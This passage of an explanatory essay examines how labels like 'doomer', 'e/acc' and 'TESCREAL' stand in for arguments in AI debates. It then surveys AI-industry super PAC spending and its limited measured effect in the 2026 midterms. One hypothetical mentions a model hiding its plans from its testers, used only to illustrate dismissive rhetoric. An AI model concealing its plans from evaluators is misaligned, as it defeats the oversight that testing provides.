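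The word "accelerationist" began as a criticism. The British theorist Benjamin Noys popularized "accelerationism" around 2010 as a name for the idea that radicals should speed up capitalism to get beyond it. In 2022 Verdon and other anonymous Twitter users, who wanted faster technological progress, used the word with pride. They called their movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism". Their opponents now use the word more loosely, sometimes for anyone who objects to a particular regulation.

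Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the parrot paper, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined "TESCREAL" as an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argued that these movements share people, ideas and a history that goes back to eugenics, and helped start the race to build human-level AI.

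All three labels can replace an argument. Suppose a researcher warns that a new model hides its plans from the people testing it. The reply "That's what doomers always say" may be true, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the model does. Listeners learn only what kind of person is supposed to believe the warning and how to feel about that person.

Labels also group people who disagree. A "doomer" may think the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 99%. Torres applies "TESCREAL" both to people who fear superintelligence and to people who want to build it quickly, although the two groups support opposite policies. Someone can reject longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, without answering Yudkowsky's argument about AI.

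Still, labels are useful, because nobody can list every member of a movement each time they mention it, and calling Verdon an accelerationist is accurate. Gebru and Torres also have a serious reason to trace where beliefs came from. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn of a danger if it is real than if it is not. Ten independent warnings would multiply the odds that the danger is real by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but ten warnings that all repeat a single source would multiply them only by 2. A shared intellectual history can therefore make agreement much weaker evidence, even if everyone is sincere.

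That argument requires evidence that particular people got their views from the same place, and a seven-part acronym isn't evidence of that. The same argument also applies to critics of AI safety who learned from one another. Someone who uses a label fairly should be able to replace it with the claim it stands for, such as "she thinks AI will probably kill everyone", without weakening the argument.

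The labels also didn't prevent the November alliance. Torres signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", on the same list as Verdon and MIRI's Nate Soares. They may still dislike each other as much as before, since signing takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to meet.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Candidates used labels too. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Two super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, but she lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

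Each of those super PACs belonged to one of two networks that support opposite AI policies. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. The details below come from Stan and from Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
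| Main donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($125 million in total) | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated nonprofit) |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic donated to a nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The nonprofit gave about $24 million to its super PACs and doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money that was.

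The advertisements were often about subjects other than AI. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai, who analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns, notes that Leading the Future funded both. Public First's arms also varied their stance on Trump by audience. ArcaMax quotes an ad that praised a Democrat in Oregon for "standing up to big pharma".

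These ads could increase dislike between the parties without changing opinions about AI. They attack or celebrate Trump's movement, but they don't link either party to a view of AI. An ad by a smaller conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, did give voters that kind of party cue. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the ad promoted AI to voters in Kansas and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The group's chairman, Tim Estes, later signed the statement against Anthropic.

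Opponents of strict regulation also used fear. Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, quotes a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's technological rise as a threat.

There is little evidence that the spending worked. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost even though his side spent more. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not clearly a defeat for Bores's policy. Without polls from before and after the ads, it's impossible to tell whether they changed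 the result.

By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on that one race, out of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Sledge's sources think the groups avoided those races because the public had turned against AI. The groups may also have wanted to be on good terms with politicians who were sure to win.

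A group that backs safe candidates can report a high success rate without persuading anyone. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network. Its candidates won 91% of their races overall, but that includes all 74 races in which they were already favorites. They won only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Losses are hard to interpret too. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, but Democrats won control of Congress that night. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost. It had also spent $960,000 to help a Republican in Alabama win his primary, and he lost in November. The swing toward Democrats alone could explain both losses.

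Data centers had a clearer effect on what candidates talked about. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found more than $45 million in spending on campaign ads that mentioned them, with both parties on the attack. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These measures tested opinion much more directly than a Senate race, but they were about buildings that use local land, water and electricity, and people who voted against one may never have thought about superintelligence.
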